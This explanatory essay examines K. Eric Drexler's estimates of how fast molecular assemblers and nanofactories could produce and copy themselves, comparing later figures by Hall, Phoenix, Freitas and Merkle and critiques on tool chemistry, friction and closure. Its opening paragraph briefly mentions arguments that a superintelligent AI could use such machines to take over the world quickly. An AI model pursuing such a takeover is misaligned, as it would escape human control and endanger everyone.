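# Drexler's estimates of how fast molecular manufacturing could produce and replicate

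## What the numbers measure, and Drexler's first estimate

Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things in which machinery guides reactive molecules into place, so that the atoms of the product sit where the design specifies. Nobody has built such a system. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide readership in 1986, and he has since calculated several times how fast the machinery could make products and copies of itself. His figures range from about 15 minutes to about a day per copy, depending on the design. They have long been discussed outside engineering, partly because Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that a superintelligent AI could use such machines to take over the world very quickly.

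The chemistry involved is called mechanosynthesis. A mechanism holds the reacting molecules and brings them together at a chosen spot, whereas in ordinary chemistry they meet by drifting about. Ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, do something similar when they join amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. In *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler cites the ribosome as a working example of each basic operation.

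An assembler is a microscopic device that builds structures by mechanosynthesis and, in some designs, can build another assembler. A nanofactory is a desktop-sized plant full of specialised molecular machines. None of these machines needs to copy itself, although the whole factory could make a second factory. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is about assemblers, but in *Engines of Creation 2.0* Drexler (2006) wrote that there was "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines" and that factories would be simpler and more efficient. His first estimate therefore concerns a machine he has since dropped, but it comes first here because its arithmetic is the simplest.

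Four measures of production speed are easy to confuse. In 2006 Drexler wrote of a 10-kilogram factory that makes 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. If it takes one hour, the factory's throughput, the mass of product it makes per unit of time, is 10 kilograms an hour. Its relative productivity, which is throughput divided by the mass of the machinery, is 24 grams per gram per day. Its replication time, the time one system needs to build a complete copy of itself, is one hour if the factory can make all its own parts. The doubling time, in which the total stock of machinery doubles, is also one hour, but only if each new factory starts work at once and never runs short of materials, power or instructions.

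A system has closure if it can make every part of itself from the supplies it receives, so closure depends on what those supplies are. Drexler notes that rabbits reproduce but need ready-made vitamins from their food. Similarly, a robot factory that receives its computer chips from outside can be much simpler than one that makes them. A replication time therefore means little without a list of the system's supplies. For a molecular machine, the main supply is feedstock, the molecules it uses as raw material.

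### The estimate of 1986

For a machine that builds by adding atoms one at a time, two numbers give the replication time:

replication time = atoms in the system ÷ atoms placed per second

Drexler based his first estimate on the number of atoms in each part of a replicator. A single assembler, a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, would contain a million atoms, enough for ten thousand moving parts of a hundred atoms each. A full replicator would need several such arms to build and several more to hold the work, at about a million atoms apiece, along with devices to read an instruction tape and process chemicals. Its largest part would be a simple mechanical computer of roughly 100 million atoms. The total comes to less than 150 million atoms. Drexler assumed a billion to leave a margin for error, and ignored the extra speed that several arms would give. At a million atoms per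 second, assembling a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

The parts list has held up reasonably well. *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a later book by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, estimates that the smallest computer-driven assembler with two arms would contain about 86 million atoms, 70 million of them in the computer. Neither this total nor Drexler's includes a realistic allowance for the instruction tape. Drexler conceded in his notes that the tape might outweigh everything else combined, but answered that a separate, simpler machine could copy it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes a design with the same arrangement that he showed to a Stanford class in 1988. It was a tube about 650 nanometres long, again with a billion atoms, and tape filled most of its interior.

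In Drexler's 1986 example, the population grows quickly because the copies also make copies. One replicator working alone for ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, builds 36 others. If every copy also replicates, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 68.7 billion. A replicator made of a billion carbon atoms has a mass of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so the whole population would weigh only 1.4 milligrams after ten hours. Reaching a ton takes about 29 more doublings, or 65 in all. That is 18 hours, so Drexler's "less than a day" is correct. He is also correct that the replicators would outweigh the Earth in under two days, since that takes 138 doublings, or 38 hours. He added that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then.

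Exponential growth of this kind is very sensitive to delay. Suppose each new replicator sits idle for 1,000 seconds before it starts work, perhaps waiting for feedstock. The replication time stays the same, but the doubling time rises to about 1,440 seconds, and after ten hours there are 39 million replicators instead of 68.7 billion.

Energy does not seem to rule out the figure. In his notes, Drexler started from experimental solar cells that produced about 60 kilowatts per kilogram of active material, and concluded that solar-powered replicators could gather enough energy to double several times an hour. The estimate depends mostly on the rate of a million atoms per second.

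### Where a million operations per second comes from

Drexler gave two reasons for it. One was that some enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, already work at about that rate. His main example was carbonic anhydrase, which turns carbon dioxide and water into bicarbonate. *Enzymes*, a review article, lists its rate as 600,000 molecules per second, and *The production and biochemical characterization of α-carbonic anhydrase from Lactobacillus rhamnosus GG* gives 1.4 million for one human form. The figure is therefore sound, but carbonic anhydrase is much faster than a typical enzyme. In *GotEnzymes*, a database of predicted rates for about 26 million enzyme-compound pairs, the median is 5 per second and three quarters of the values lie between 1 and 100. A single arm placing 5 atoms per second would need more than six years to place a billion.

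Carbonic anhydrase's task is also easy. It repeatedly makes the same small change to the same kind of small molecule, without building anything. The ribosome, which does build to instructions, adds about 20 amino acids per second to a protein.

Drexler answered that enzymes waste nearly all their time. Making or breaking a bond takes about a trillionth of a second, and the rest of the time passes while molecules drift in, wait for a random jolt to start the reaction, and drift out. A conveyor and a powered arm could eliminate the drifting. The wait for the jolt is harder to dismiss because it grows exponentially with the reaction's energy barrier. Mehta and Kondev (2025), in *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?*, calculate that raising the barrier from 0.4 to 0.5 electronvolts lengthens the minimum copying time of a simple cell from about 10 seconds to about 480.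 How much a machine could shorten the wait for the jolt depends on the specific reaction, so it can't be inferred from carbonic anhydrase.

His second, mechanical reason was that small things move back and forth more often than large ones. If an arm of length L shrinks while the stress in its material stays constant, the force it can bear scales as its cross-section, L², and its mass scales as L³, so its acceleration scales as 1/L. The time it needs to sweep through its own length scales as the square root of distance over acceleration, which is proportional to L. An arm half as long therefore takes half the time for each stroke, at the same speed.

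An assembler arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and so, by this rule, could move fifty million times as often. A million strokes per second corresponds to a person moving an arm about once a minute. An arm 15 nanometres long that swings out and back a million times a second averages only 3 centimetres per second. *Scaling of Classical Mechanical Systems*, a set of teaching notes that tabulates such rules from Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*, cautions that the rules come from large-scale mechanics and must break down at the atomic level. Still, with a margin of fifty, the motion looks like the safer half of the assumption.

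But placing an atom may take more than one stroke, because the arm has to fetch the atom and perhaps also change tools or check the result. Drexler accepted that checking would slow things somewhat. At ten strokes per atom and a million strokes per second, copying a billion atoms would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. That tenfold slowdown would be larger than the margin he gained by rounding 150 million atoms up to a billion.

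### Two rules for shrinking a machine

Shrinking a machine also changes how much it can make for its weight. Two different rules are in circulation, and they differ enormously. Both come from the same expression:

relative productivity = operations per second × mass added per operation ÷ mass of the machine

Operations per second go as 1/L and the mass of the machine as L³. What remains is the mass added per operation.

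If each operation adds a fixed mass, such as one atom, relative productivity rises as 1/L⁴. Chris Phoenix (2005), in *Developing Molecular Manufacturing*, illustrated this with a scanning probe microscope, which can move single atoms with a fine tip. His microscope weighs 2 kilograms, measures 10 centimetres and deposits ten carbon atoms per second. It would take around 10²⁵ seconds, or hundreds of millions of billions of years, to deposit its own mass. (Phoenix gives 10²⁶, apparently by mistake.) If it were a million times smaller, at 100 nanometres, its relative productivity would be 10²⁴ times higher and it would deposit its own mass in about 10 seconds. This scaling is why building atom by atom looks reasonable with Drexler's arms, even though it looks absurd with laboratory instruments.

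Such arms may still be slow to build large objects. Drexler considered a flat sheet of arms, each covering a patch 100 atoms wide, with 10,000 atoms in each layer. If each arm places a million atoms per second, the sheet lays down a hundred layers per second. At that rate, building up the thickness of paper takes about an hour, and a slab one metre thick takes over a year.

The remedy is convergent assembly, in which small machines make small parts, larger machines join these into larger parts, and so on up to full size. Each machine handles parts in proportion to its own size. The mass added per operation and the mass of the machine both scale as L³, so they cancel, and relative productivity rises only as 1/L. Freitas and Merkle give an example in which a module takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre blocks into a one-metre block. A module half the size takes 50 seconds, so four of them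 keep the large one supplied, and the same holds for some thirty halvings down to a nanometre. They calculate that the whole factory could make its own volume in about 1,600 seconds. That figure depends directly on the 100 seconds, which they chose for illustration.

Drexler's own claim for factories uses the 1/L rule, under which parts a million times smaller give a million times the productivity per unit mass. But this gain applies only to the smallest machines. The full system's throughput depends on the last and largest stage, so Drexler puts the system's productivity close to that of final assembly in an ordinary factory. His argument doesn't support applying the millionfold gain, let alone the 1/L⁴ rule, to a whole nanofactory.

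### Bacteria as a benchmark

Drexler correctly remarked that a bacterium takes about 1,000 seconds to copy itself under good conditions. *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, doubles in 20 minutes in a rich medium. *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh species, doubles in 9.4 minutes, according to *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens*. Freitas and Merkle fitted a curve to 126 species and found that replication time rises as the fourth root of mass. Their formula gives about 1,200 seconds for a mass of 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, though this extends the curve to a mass fifty times smaller than a typical bacterium's. They also plotted an assembler of their own design, which would replicate at least a thousand times more slowly than living things of its size.

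Biologists use Drexler's formula too. A ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids and adds about 20 per second to a growing protein, so it needs at least six minutes to make its own protein parts. In *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* (2023), Abner, Šverns and colleagues put this limit at 362 seconds, then add the rest of a simplified cell piece by piece. When the cell also has to make its own amino acids, the minimum rises to 962 seconds. For their most complete cells, it is 936 seconds if the surroundings supply the building blocks and 2,474 seconds, more than two and a half times as long, if the cell must make them from simple nutrients.

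Bacteria reach these speeds with many slow ribosomes, though, while Drexler's machine uses one fast arm. The model cell of Abner and colleagues that takes 936 seconds has about 25,000 ribosomes, which together place roughly half a million amino acids, or several million atoms, per second. Drexler's design could also use more arms. A hundred would add only about 100 million atoms to the machine, well within his margin, and each would need to place 10,000 atoms per second to finish in the same 1,000 seconds. That is still far more than the few hundred per second that a ribosome places. The machine would also have to deliver feedstock and instructions to a hundred places at once.

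The bacterial comparison shows that no law of physics forbids a microscopic system from copying itself in a quarter of an hour, given suitable supplies, so the figure is not absurd on its face. It gives much less support to a replicator made of diamondoid, Drexler's term for stiff, densely bonded material resembling diamond. Bacteria build soft molecules in water, using reactions refined over billions of years of evolution, and none of those reactions makes diamond. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, adds that bacteria depend on a whole food web for their supplies, and that there may be no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms that can copy itself in practice. He does not prove this, but dividing the number of atoms by a speed cannot refute it, because the calculation assumes that a working arrangement exists.

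## The output and replication figures in Nanosystems

Drexler's next figures come from *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that expands the doctoral thesis he wrote at MIT under Marvin Minsky, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The first chapter opens with a list, quoted in Rintamaki's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024), of capabilities that Drexler considered physically possible and practical to build. Three items concern production speed. Mechanosynthesis would run at more than 10⁶ operations per device per second. A system would assemble a kilogram of objects in less than 10⁴ seconds (about 2 hours 47 minutes). Production systems would also double the capital stock, meaning all the production machinery, in less than 10⁴ seconds.

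The million operations per second is familiar from 1986. The other two claims are about a factory, which Drexler describes in chapter 14.

### How the factory works

The raw material arrives as a solution of small organic molecules. Rotors at the intake have pockets that fit one kind of molecule. As a rotor turns, each pocket binds a molecule from the solution and carries it to the inside of the factory, where a mechanism pushes it out. Several rotors in a row filter out the wrong molecules, and the right ones leave in an orderly stream, all facing the same way.

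Molecular mills then do most of the chemistry. A mill is an assembly line of belts and rollers. One belt carries reactive molecules and another carries half-built parts. Where the belts meet, the molecules press against the parts and bond to them. Each meeting point, or station, repeats a single operation, so it needs no instructions. The mills produce building blocks 0.1 to 1 micrometre across.

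Above one micrometre, programmable arms join the blocks in whatever order the product requires. Drexler also includes some arms that work with small molecular fragments, to make unusual blocks that don't justify a mill of their own. Freitas and Merkle quote his 1991 popular description of such an arm. In it, each tool comes loaded with a few atoms and works once, then the arm draws the spent tool down a tube in its middle and a new one comes up. The whole cycle takes about a microsecond, so the figure of a million operations per second already includes tool changes, which could have slowed the 1986 machine considerably.

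The rest is convergent assembly. The factory has ten stages, and in each successive stage larger machines join larger parts at lower frequencies. About an hour after a cycle starts, the factory delivers a product that weighs a kilogram and measures about 20 centimetres. Ten stages are enough to get from molecules to something that size. If each stage joins a thousand pieces, its product is ten times as long as each piece, so ten stages lead from 0.3 nanometres to 3 metres.

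The factory would run fairly cool. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Drexler's figures imply that the mills, rotors and computers would lose about 3 megajoules per kilogram of product, and joining the blocks would add another 0.5 to 1. At a kilogram per hour, losing 4 megajoules per kilogram amounts to about 1.1 kilowatts, the output of a small electric heater. The chemistry also releases energy, because it burns the hydrogen in the feedstock and keeps the carbon. Drexler estimated a surplus of 12 megajoules per kilogram before the blocks are joined, so the factory would generate more power than it used.

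These low losses depend on nearly reversible chemistry, which wastes little energy at each step. For the irreversible reactions that are easiest to imagine, Drexler estimated losses of about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The same factory would then have to dissipate 28 kilowatts. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher who developed several of these designs further, said that essentially all proposals at the time were of this wasteful kind.

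### From a kilogram an hour to a copy an hour

The factory weighs about a kilogram, so it produces its own mass in an hour. Freitas and Merkle say it could copy itself in about an hour if it can make all of its own components, a requirement called the closure condition. Output by weight does not show whether the factory meets this condition.

Drexler did consider how the factories themselves would be made. Part of section 14.4 of *Nanosystems* is titled "Manufacture of manufacturing systems", and in 2013 Drexler wrote that the products would include the kinds of components and assemblies that similar factories need. But Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, pointed out a difficulty with the mills. Each station performs only one operation, so every new kind of part requires new stations, and the factory has to make the parts for those stations too. Nobody had worked out how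 many stations a set would need to make all its own parts. Phoenix thought such a set was possible but perhaps large and hard to design, and he left mills out of his own factory design.

The one-hour figure also implies that only a small part of the factory's mass does chemistry. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. To place them all in an hour, the factory needs 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms, each placing a million atoms per second, for a total of 1.4 × 10²² atoms per second. J. Storrs Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, puts Drexler's arm at 4 million atoms without its base, gripper, working tip or motors, so 10 million seems a fair allowance for a complete arm. All the arms together would then weigh about 3 grams.

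Each of these arms could build its own mass in ten seconds. The factory takes 360 times as long because the arms also have to supply the atoms for the other 997 grams:

replication time = time one device needs to build its own mass ÷ devices' share of the total mass

With 10 seconds and a share of 0.28%, the formula gives about 3,600 seconds. It helps compare designs, since a system can be slow either because its molecular devices are slow or because they make up little of its mass.

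Much of the other 997 grams may be larger machinery. Every stage has to handle the same kilogram per hour, and relative productivity is inversely proportional to machine size, so a stage whose machines are ten times larger needs ten times the mass of machinery. If machines of all sizes had the same proportions, the last stage would weigh about nine times as much as all the earlier ones together. The factory also needs intake rotors, computers, cooling channels, walls and spares, and it must hold the unfinished parts moving between stages.

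Phoenix's mass budget for his own factory is quite different, because its large machines only lift light blocks into place. He calculated that a cable weighing half a milligram could hold a 5-centimetre diamond cube. Of the factory's 9.4 kilograms, 7 kilograms are computers and fabricators (small programmable machines that do the chemistry), 1 kilogram is interior walls and 1 kilogram is assembly machinery. Bracing and the outer shell make up the rest. More than a third of the fabricators are spares, because he expected background radiation to disable around 10 billion of them in each production run.

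The hour isn't a chemical limit either, since another 3 grams of arms would halve the time needed to place the atoms. But the large machines would have to keep up, and the factory would have to shed heat at least twice as fast. More stages need not add much delay. In Freitas and Merkle's example, the final stage takes 100 seconds and all the earlier stages together take only about another 100, so an empty factory delivers its first product after about 200 seconds and another every 100 seconds after that.

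### The minimal assembler

Section 16.3 of *Nanosystems* describes a much slower machine. Chapter 16 covers how to get from existing technology to the factory, and in this section Drexler wanted the simplest system that could build diamondoid structures. Freitas and Merkle describe it as a sealed box about 100 nanometres across, with about 100 moving parts and 2 × 10⁷ atoms, floating in a solution of feedstock. It performs about 200 operations per second. If each operation adds one atom, the machine takes 10⁵ seconds, or 28 hours, to place as many atoms as it contains. Drexler rounded this to about a day.

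The machine has one-fiftieth as many atoms as the 1986 replicator but works 5,000 times more slowly, so making a copy takes 100 times as long.

Most of the slowness comes from the way the operator controls the machine, which has no computer or motor on board. An external source sends sound waves through the liquid, and small pistons inside the machine move when the pressure passes their thresholds. One version has 20 classes of piston with thresholds 1,000 atmospheres apart, though pistons a hundred times larger would allow steps of only 10 atmospheres. To get from the third class to the ninth, the pressure has to pass through all the thresholds in between, which moves those pistons too. The pressure can change ten million times per second, so at 200 operations per second, each operation takes 50,000 pressure changes.

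The other reason is that a single general-purpose manipulator does nearly everything. It works the other mechanisms by pushing their levers, moves parts between clamps and jigs, and removes waste. Each feedstock molecule comes with a handle of several dozen atoms, and the discarded handles take up more room than the product. Drexler accepted long command sequences in exchange for simple hardware and the ability to drive any number of identical machines at once from one sound source.

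A later design by Merkle suggests that the sound control is the bottleneck. His assembler also took its instructions as pressure pulses, and he calculated that it would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. He thought the same mechanisms could run ten times faster without the pulses, which would cut the time to about three hours.

The estimate of "about a day" covers only the time the minimal assembler needs to build an object of its own complexity. Freitas and Merkle object that Drexler gives no method for separating a finished copy without disturbing the parent's sealed interior. Errors would also spoil some copies. Drexler allowed one error per 10⁸ operations, and each copy takes 2 × 10⁷ operations, so nearly one copy in five would contain an error.

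### Later estimates

Hall compared the two kinds of machine by taking an extreme example of each. His simple system is an arm with a receiver for broadcast instructions, about 10⁷ atoms in all. He assumes it performs a million steps per second and needs 10,000 steps to place each atom, so it places 100 atoms per second and copies itself in 28 hours. The minimal assembler takes the same time, but I would not count that as confirmation, since both figures come from round numbers for deliberately simple machines.

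Drexler's complex system has about 100 mills for gears, shafts and other parts, along with conveyors and manipulators that assemble them. It contains 2 × 10¹² atoms and places 10¹⁵ per second, so it could copy itself in 2 milliseconds.

Hall chose the numbers behind the 2-millisecond figure to mark an extreme, not to make a forecast. His conveyor belts run at 10 metres per second. Even at the low energy use given in *Nanosystems*, 4 megajoules per kilogram, a machine that builds its own mass every 2 milliseconds would give off 2 gigawatts of heat per kilogram.

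His more useful result concerns the time it takes to get from one tiny machine to large-scale production, which he defines as placing 10²⁰ atoms per second, or about 7 grams an hour. The simple system needs 60 doublings to reach that level, or 69 days. Alternatively, simple systems could build the first complex one. A single simple system would need over 600 years for this, so it should make copies of itself first. If it goes through *k* generations of length *g* before the switch, and the simple and complex systems contain *s* and *S* atoms, then

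total time = *g* × (*k* + *S* ÷ (*s* × 2ᵏ))

The total time is shortest when *s* × 2ᵏ equals *S* × ln 2, which is when the simple systems together contain 69% as many atoms as the complex system, after about 17 generations. The simple systems spend 472 hours multiplying to 131,072 and another 42 hours building the complex system, for a total of 21.5 days. The complex system then needs only 34 milliseconds to reach large-scale production. Hall estimated that a series of intermediate designs would cut the total to a week and a half. But all the designs would have to be ready in advance, so he concluded that design time would be the real limit.

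Phoenix's factory is slower than the one in *Nanosystems* because he assumed more primitive machinery. Each fabricator takes three hours to build a block of its own size, 200 nanometres across, and the whole factory produces 4 kilograms in that time. The factory can copy itself in three or four production runs, or 9 to 12 hours. Two or three runs supply the mass, and one more allows for replacing blocks that radiation has damaged. He calculated that building the full factory from a single fabricator would take at least about 40 days, if every design works the first time. Phoenix called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible", since no detailed fabricator design existed. His factory would need about 200 kilowatts, over a hundred times as much per kilogram of product as Drexler's factory dissipates.

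Authors differ on the weight of a factory that makes a kilogram an hour. Freitas (2006), in *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, cites section 14.4 of *Nanosystems* but assumes a 10-kilogram machine, which would need ten hours to produce its own mass.

Drexler gave two very different figures in 2015. One appears in *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's investigation of the technology. Drexler started from a conveyor that moves at 10 centimetres per second with parts one nanometre apart, which allows 100 million reactions per second. To be cautious, he cut this by a factor of 100, to a million. At that rate, a factory could make enough parts for another metre-scale factory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling. By the formula above, molecular devices would need to make up about 1% of the factory's mass, if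 they are as heavy as the arms in the earlier example.

The other figure is for the first, primitive systems. Drexler's (2015) slides for a US Department of Energy workshop, *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, describe devices 50 to 100 nanometres across that work in solution and add ready-made molecular blocks about a nanometre wide. He put their output at "grams per gram per day?" (the question mark is his). This seems reasonable for the design. A device of 10⁻¹⁵ grams that adds blocks of about 10⁻²¹ grams must add a million blocks per day, or 12 per second, to produce its own mass. Its motors would make over 1,000 steps per second, which leaves more than 80 steps for each block. But the figure is a relative productivity and not a replication rate, because the devices form by self-assembly and chemists supply the blocks.

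| Source | Design | Output | Time per copy | Time to large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nanosystems*, chapter 14 | 1 kg factory with mills and arms | 1 kg per hour | About 1 hour, given closure | Not stated |
| *Nanosystems*, section 16.3 | Minimal assembler, 2 × 10⁷ atoms | 200 operations per second | About a day | Not stated |
| Hall | Simple system, 10⁷ atoms | 100 atoms per second | 28 hours | 69 days |
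| Hall | Complex system, 2 × 10¹² atoms | 10¹⁵ atoms per second | 2 milliseconds | 21.5 days, starting from one simple system |
| Phoenix | 9.4 kg factory without mills | 4 kg per 3 hours | 9 to 12 hours | At least 40 days, starting from one fabricator |
| Open Philanthropy | Drexler's metre-scale factory | 10⁶ operations per device per second | About 1,000 seconds, for the parts only | Not stated |
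| Drexler | Early devices in solution | "Grams per gram per day?" | Not stated | Not stated |

### Why Drexler moved to factories

In 1992 Drexler still saw a microscopic machine that could copy itself as a useful step towards the factory. By 2015 he expected instead to start with molecular 3D printers that work in solution, use them to build more capable machines, and reach dry factories for hard materials by gradual improvement.

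The main argument for factories is efficiency. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that high throughput requires devices specialised for particular molecules, and that a factory becomes general-purpose by combining many of them. Hall's model helps explain why a lone replicator can't do the same. If a replicator consists mostly of its arm, a second arm doubles both its speed and the work of copying it, so it replicates no faster. Specialised machines do help, because they are simpler and faster, but only if there is enough work to keep them busy. A station that attaches one kind of molecule in one position would be idle most of the time in a replicator with 100 moving parts, but can run constantly in a factory.

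A factory also eases the closure problem. Hall argued that the machines should stay attached together in a shared clean space. In his scheme, each machine copies itself for only a few generations and then builds something else, so a self-contained, free-floating design like a bacterium is probably not the best for the overall process. If the machines share a supply system, no single machine needs to be able to make all of itself, as long as the whole collection can. He noted that the automated fabrication machines of his day could make parts smaller than themselves, but not machines of their own size. The drawback is that the factory needs a system to distribute materials and instructions.

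Drexler may also have wanted to distance himself from "grey goo", the scenario in which replicators multiply out of control and consume the Earth. Rintamaki describes how public fear of it, which dated back to *Engines of Creation*, helped turn scientists and funders against Drexler's programme. In 2015 Drexler said that the scenario had nothing to do with factory-style machinery. It is hard to tell how much this concern influenced him, but the efficiency argument doesn't depend on it. Factories can still multiply, but Drexler expected that one would most likely make another as several separate pieces, which someone would then have to fit together and connect to feedstock, power and cooling.

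## Whether the assumed speeds and chemistry are attainable

Nobody has measured the speeds and error rates behind Drexler's figures, because nobody has built the machines. In *A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review of the US government's nanotechnology programme, a National Research Council committee concluded that one can calculate the speed, error rate, efficiency and range of reactions of the systems he proposed, but that nobody could yet predict them reliably. Critics have disputed all of these quantities. If correct, some of their objections would lengthen the replication time by a factor one can estimate, while others would mean that the machines could not work at all.

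### Making the tool let go

A tool that handles single atoms has to hold each one with a chemical bond, so it can release the atom only by breaking that bond while the atom's new bond to the workpiece survives. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) compares this to laying bricks with a hand that is glued to each brick and has to be torn off.

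titotal works through a simulation study from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. The tool is a small carbon cage with germanium atoms at two of its corners, and it carries a pair of carbon atoms between them. It has to press the pair onto a diamond surface and withdraw. Pressing is easy, since the pair bonds to the surface and the energy falls by about 3 electronvolts. Withdrawing takes about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanism can supply by pulling. But pulling doesn't determine which bonds break, and it takes less energy to rip the pair off the surface again than to leave it there. In the simulated runs, the germanium tool failed to deposit the pair four times out of five. A silicon version failed every time.

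A later paper reported a more detailed simulation in which the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found this surprising, because the system would always have to end in the higher-energy state, but admitted not knowing the method well enough to judge it. Rintamaki argues that simulations in this field are better at ruling out designs than confirming them, and the conflicting results for this tool support him.

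If a failed attempt leaves the tool and the surface unharmed, the machine can try again, so even a tool that often fails might allow fairly fast replication. If one attempt in five succeeded, Drexler's 1986 estimate of the replication time would rise from 17 minutes to about 83, plus the time needed to detect each failure. Failures that damage the workpiece are much more serious, because the damage accumulates.

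The same study found that the tools can disable each other. Two tools that meet with their carbon pairs facing will fuse. A tool that touches the side of another can pull hydrogen atoms off it, and these then block the first tool's carbon pair. titotal accepts that a designer could in theory keep the tools apart, which would require extra space more than extra time.

The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley had made a similar objection in 2001. He argued that atoms would cling to whatever manipulated them, a problem he called "sticky fingers". His "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction takes about ten atoms around the site, and they wouldn't fit. According to Rintamaki, Drexler replied that experimenters had already placed individual atoms, and that about three atoms at the site are enough. This seems a good answer to "fat fingers". "Sticky fingers" is still a fair question,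 but one has to ask it separately for each tool and surface.

Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham was the only experimental group to join the Nanofactory Collaboration. Moriarty was a sceptic who in 2004 had called even the basic reaction "practically near-impossible", partly because nobody knew how to line up one tool with another. His group started work on diamond in 2008 and after ten months had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface.

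Moriarty told titotal that the microscope's tip was the main problem. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare. The group turned to silicon, where it used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

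Moriarty's group never got far enough on diamond to test the carbon tool. The experiments failed because the group couldn't get clear images of the surface. A finished factory wouldn't need such images, but the people who build the first one probably would.

titotal's objections are about whether anyone can build the machinery. The essay doesn't recalculate the replication time, and an unreliable tool or a blurred image doesn't by itself imply a different one.

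### Friction and heat

The physicist Richard Jones argues on his blog Soft Machines that *Nanosystems* substantially underestimates friction and energy loss at the nanoscale. Drexler expected very little friction between atomically smooth diamond surfaces. Freitas and Merkle reply that designers have taken the problem seriously for decades, and that in 1987 Drexler analysed how a bearing's symmetry can keep its static friction low. When the atoms of two hard surfaces don't line up, the forces on some atoms resist sliding while the forces on others assist it, so they largely cancel.

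Experimenters demonstrated this effect, called superlubricity, in 2004. *Superlubricity* (Martin and Erdemir, 2018) describes hard surfaces that slide over each other with almost no resistance. It is less certain that a machine with many kinds of moving parts would run with so little resistance.

Rintamaki considers friction the main threat to the claim that production systems could double in under 10⁴ seconds. Researchers studying Drexler's mechanical computers, which calculate with sliding rods, found more sources of friction than he had counted. Losses in motors, gearboxes and sensors might also compound. Rintamaki includes a reply from Mark Friedenbach, who says the problems of sliding rods wouldn't occur in the motors or gearboxes. Rintamaki answers that friction in nanomachines is still poorly understood and needs to be studied experimentally.

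Simulation can help a little in judging whether the assumed speeds are attainable. *Evaluating The Friction Of Rotary Joints In Molecular Machines* (Hogg, Moses and Allis, 2017) estimates the drag in a molecular bearing from the random fluctuations in a simulation of its atoms, since the same atomic motions cause both the drag and the fluctuations. But the estimate can only be as accurate as the simulated forces.

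How much would extra friction slow the factory in *Nanosystems*, which makes a kilogram an hour and gives off 1.1 kilowatts? Suppose that all the heat comes from drag and that drag is proportional to speed. A factory at half speed then loses half as much energy per kilogram and makes half as many kilograms per hour, so its heat output falls to a quarter:

heat output ∝ friction × speed²

With the same cooling, a hundredfold increase in friction would slow the factory only tenfold, to ten hours per kilogram. Friction would have to be nearly 30,000 times higher for a kilogram to take a week.

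Chemical losses don't fall when the machinery slows down, so they matter more. Irreversible reactions that waste 100 megajoules per kilogram would limit a factory with 1.1 kilowatts of cooling to a kilogram every 25 hours. However, the cooling could be much stronger. Drexler's coolant is a liquid carrying small packages of ice, which melt on the way through. By Rintamaki's figures, it absorbs about 120 kilojoules per litre, so a quarter of a litre per second would remove the 28 kilowatts of heat that these reactions produce at full speed.

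For a factory with plenty of power and coolant, moderate errors in the friction estimates would increase energy use more than replication time. Parts that jam or wear out, however, could slow replication. Rintamaki also criticises Drexler for assuming that failures are quick and easy to detect. A part that deteriorates slowly could make faulty products for some time before anyone noticed.

### Generality and closure

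Szabo argued that a machine that can make many things will be slower than one that makes a single thing. The ribosome, for example, is more versatile than carbonic anhydrase but far slower. This tradeoff makes it less plausible that a single arm could put any atom anywhere at a million atoms per second. The single-purpose stations in Drexler's mills avoid the problem, but the factory needs a great many kinds of them.

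A rough calculation suggests that generality would cost such a factory size more than speed. Suppose a set of mills makes *p* kinds of part in equal numbers. Each part contains *a* atoms, and each atom has its own station, which itself consists of *m* atoms. The whole set then has *p* × *a* × *m* atoms. If every station adds *f* atoms per second, the set places *p* × *a* × *f* atoms per second, so

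time to place its own number of atoms = (*p* × *a* × *m*) ÷ (*p* × *a* × *f*) = *m* ÷ *f*

The replication time doesn't depend on the number of kinds of part. With a million atoms per station and a million operations per second, it is one second for ten kinds or for ten thousand. A real system would take longer, since conveyors and assembly machinery add mass and some stations would stand idle. The number of stations, however, does grow with the number of kinds. Making 1,000 kinds of part with 10,000 atoms each requires ten million stations, all of which have to work. Together they would contain 10¹³ atoms, half a million times as many as Drexler's minimal assembler.

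Szabo doubts whether any small diamondoid replicator could exist, and only a complete design or a working machine could settle the question. His doubt applies more strongly to a sealed box of 10⁷ atoms than to a factory, which has far more room for specialised parts.

### Carbon on silicon

Research on building diamond by mechanosynthesis is now active, although in 2023 titotal called it "fairly dead" and said a new technique might revive it. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has a large team working on mechanosynthesis, including Freitas and Merkle. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team can place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon and then add more carbon to them.

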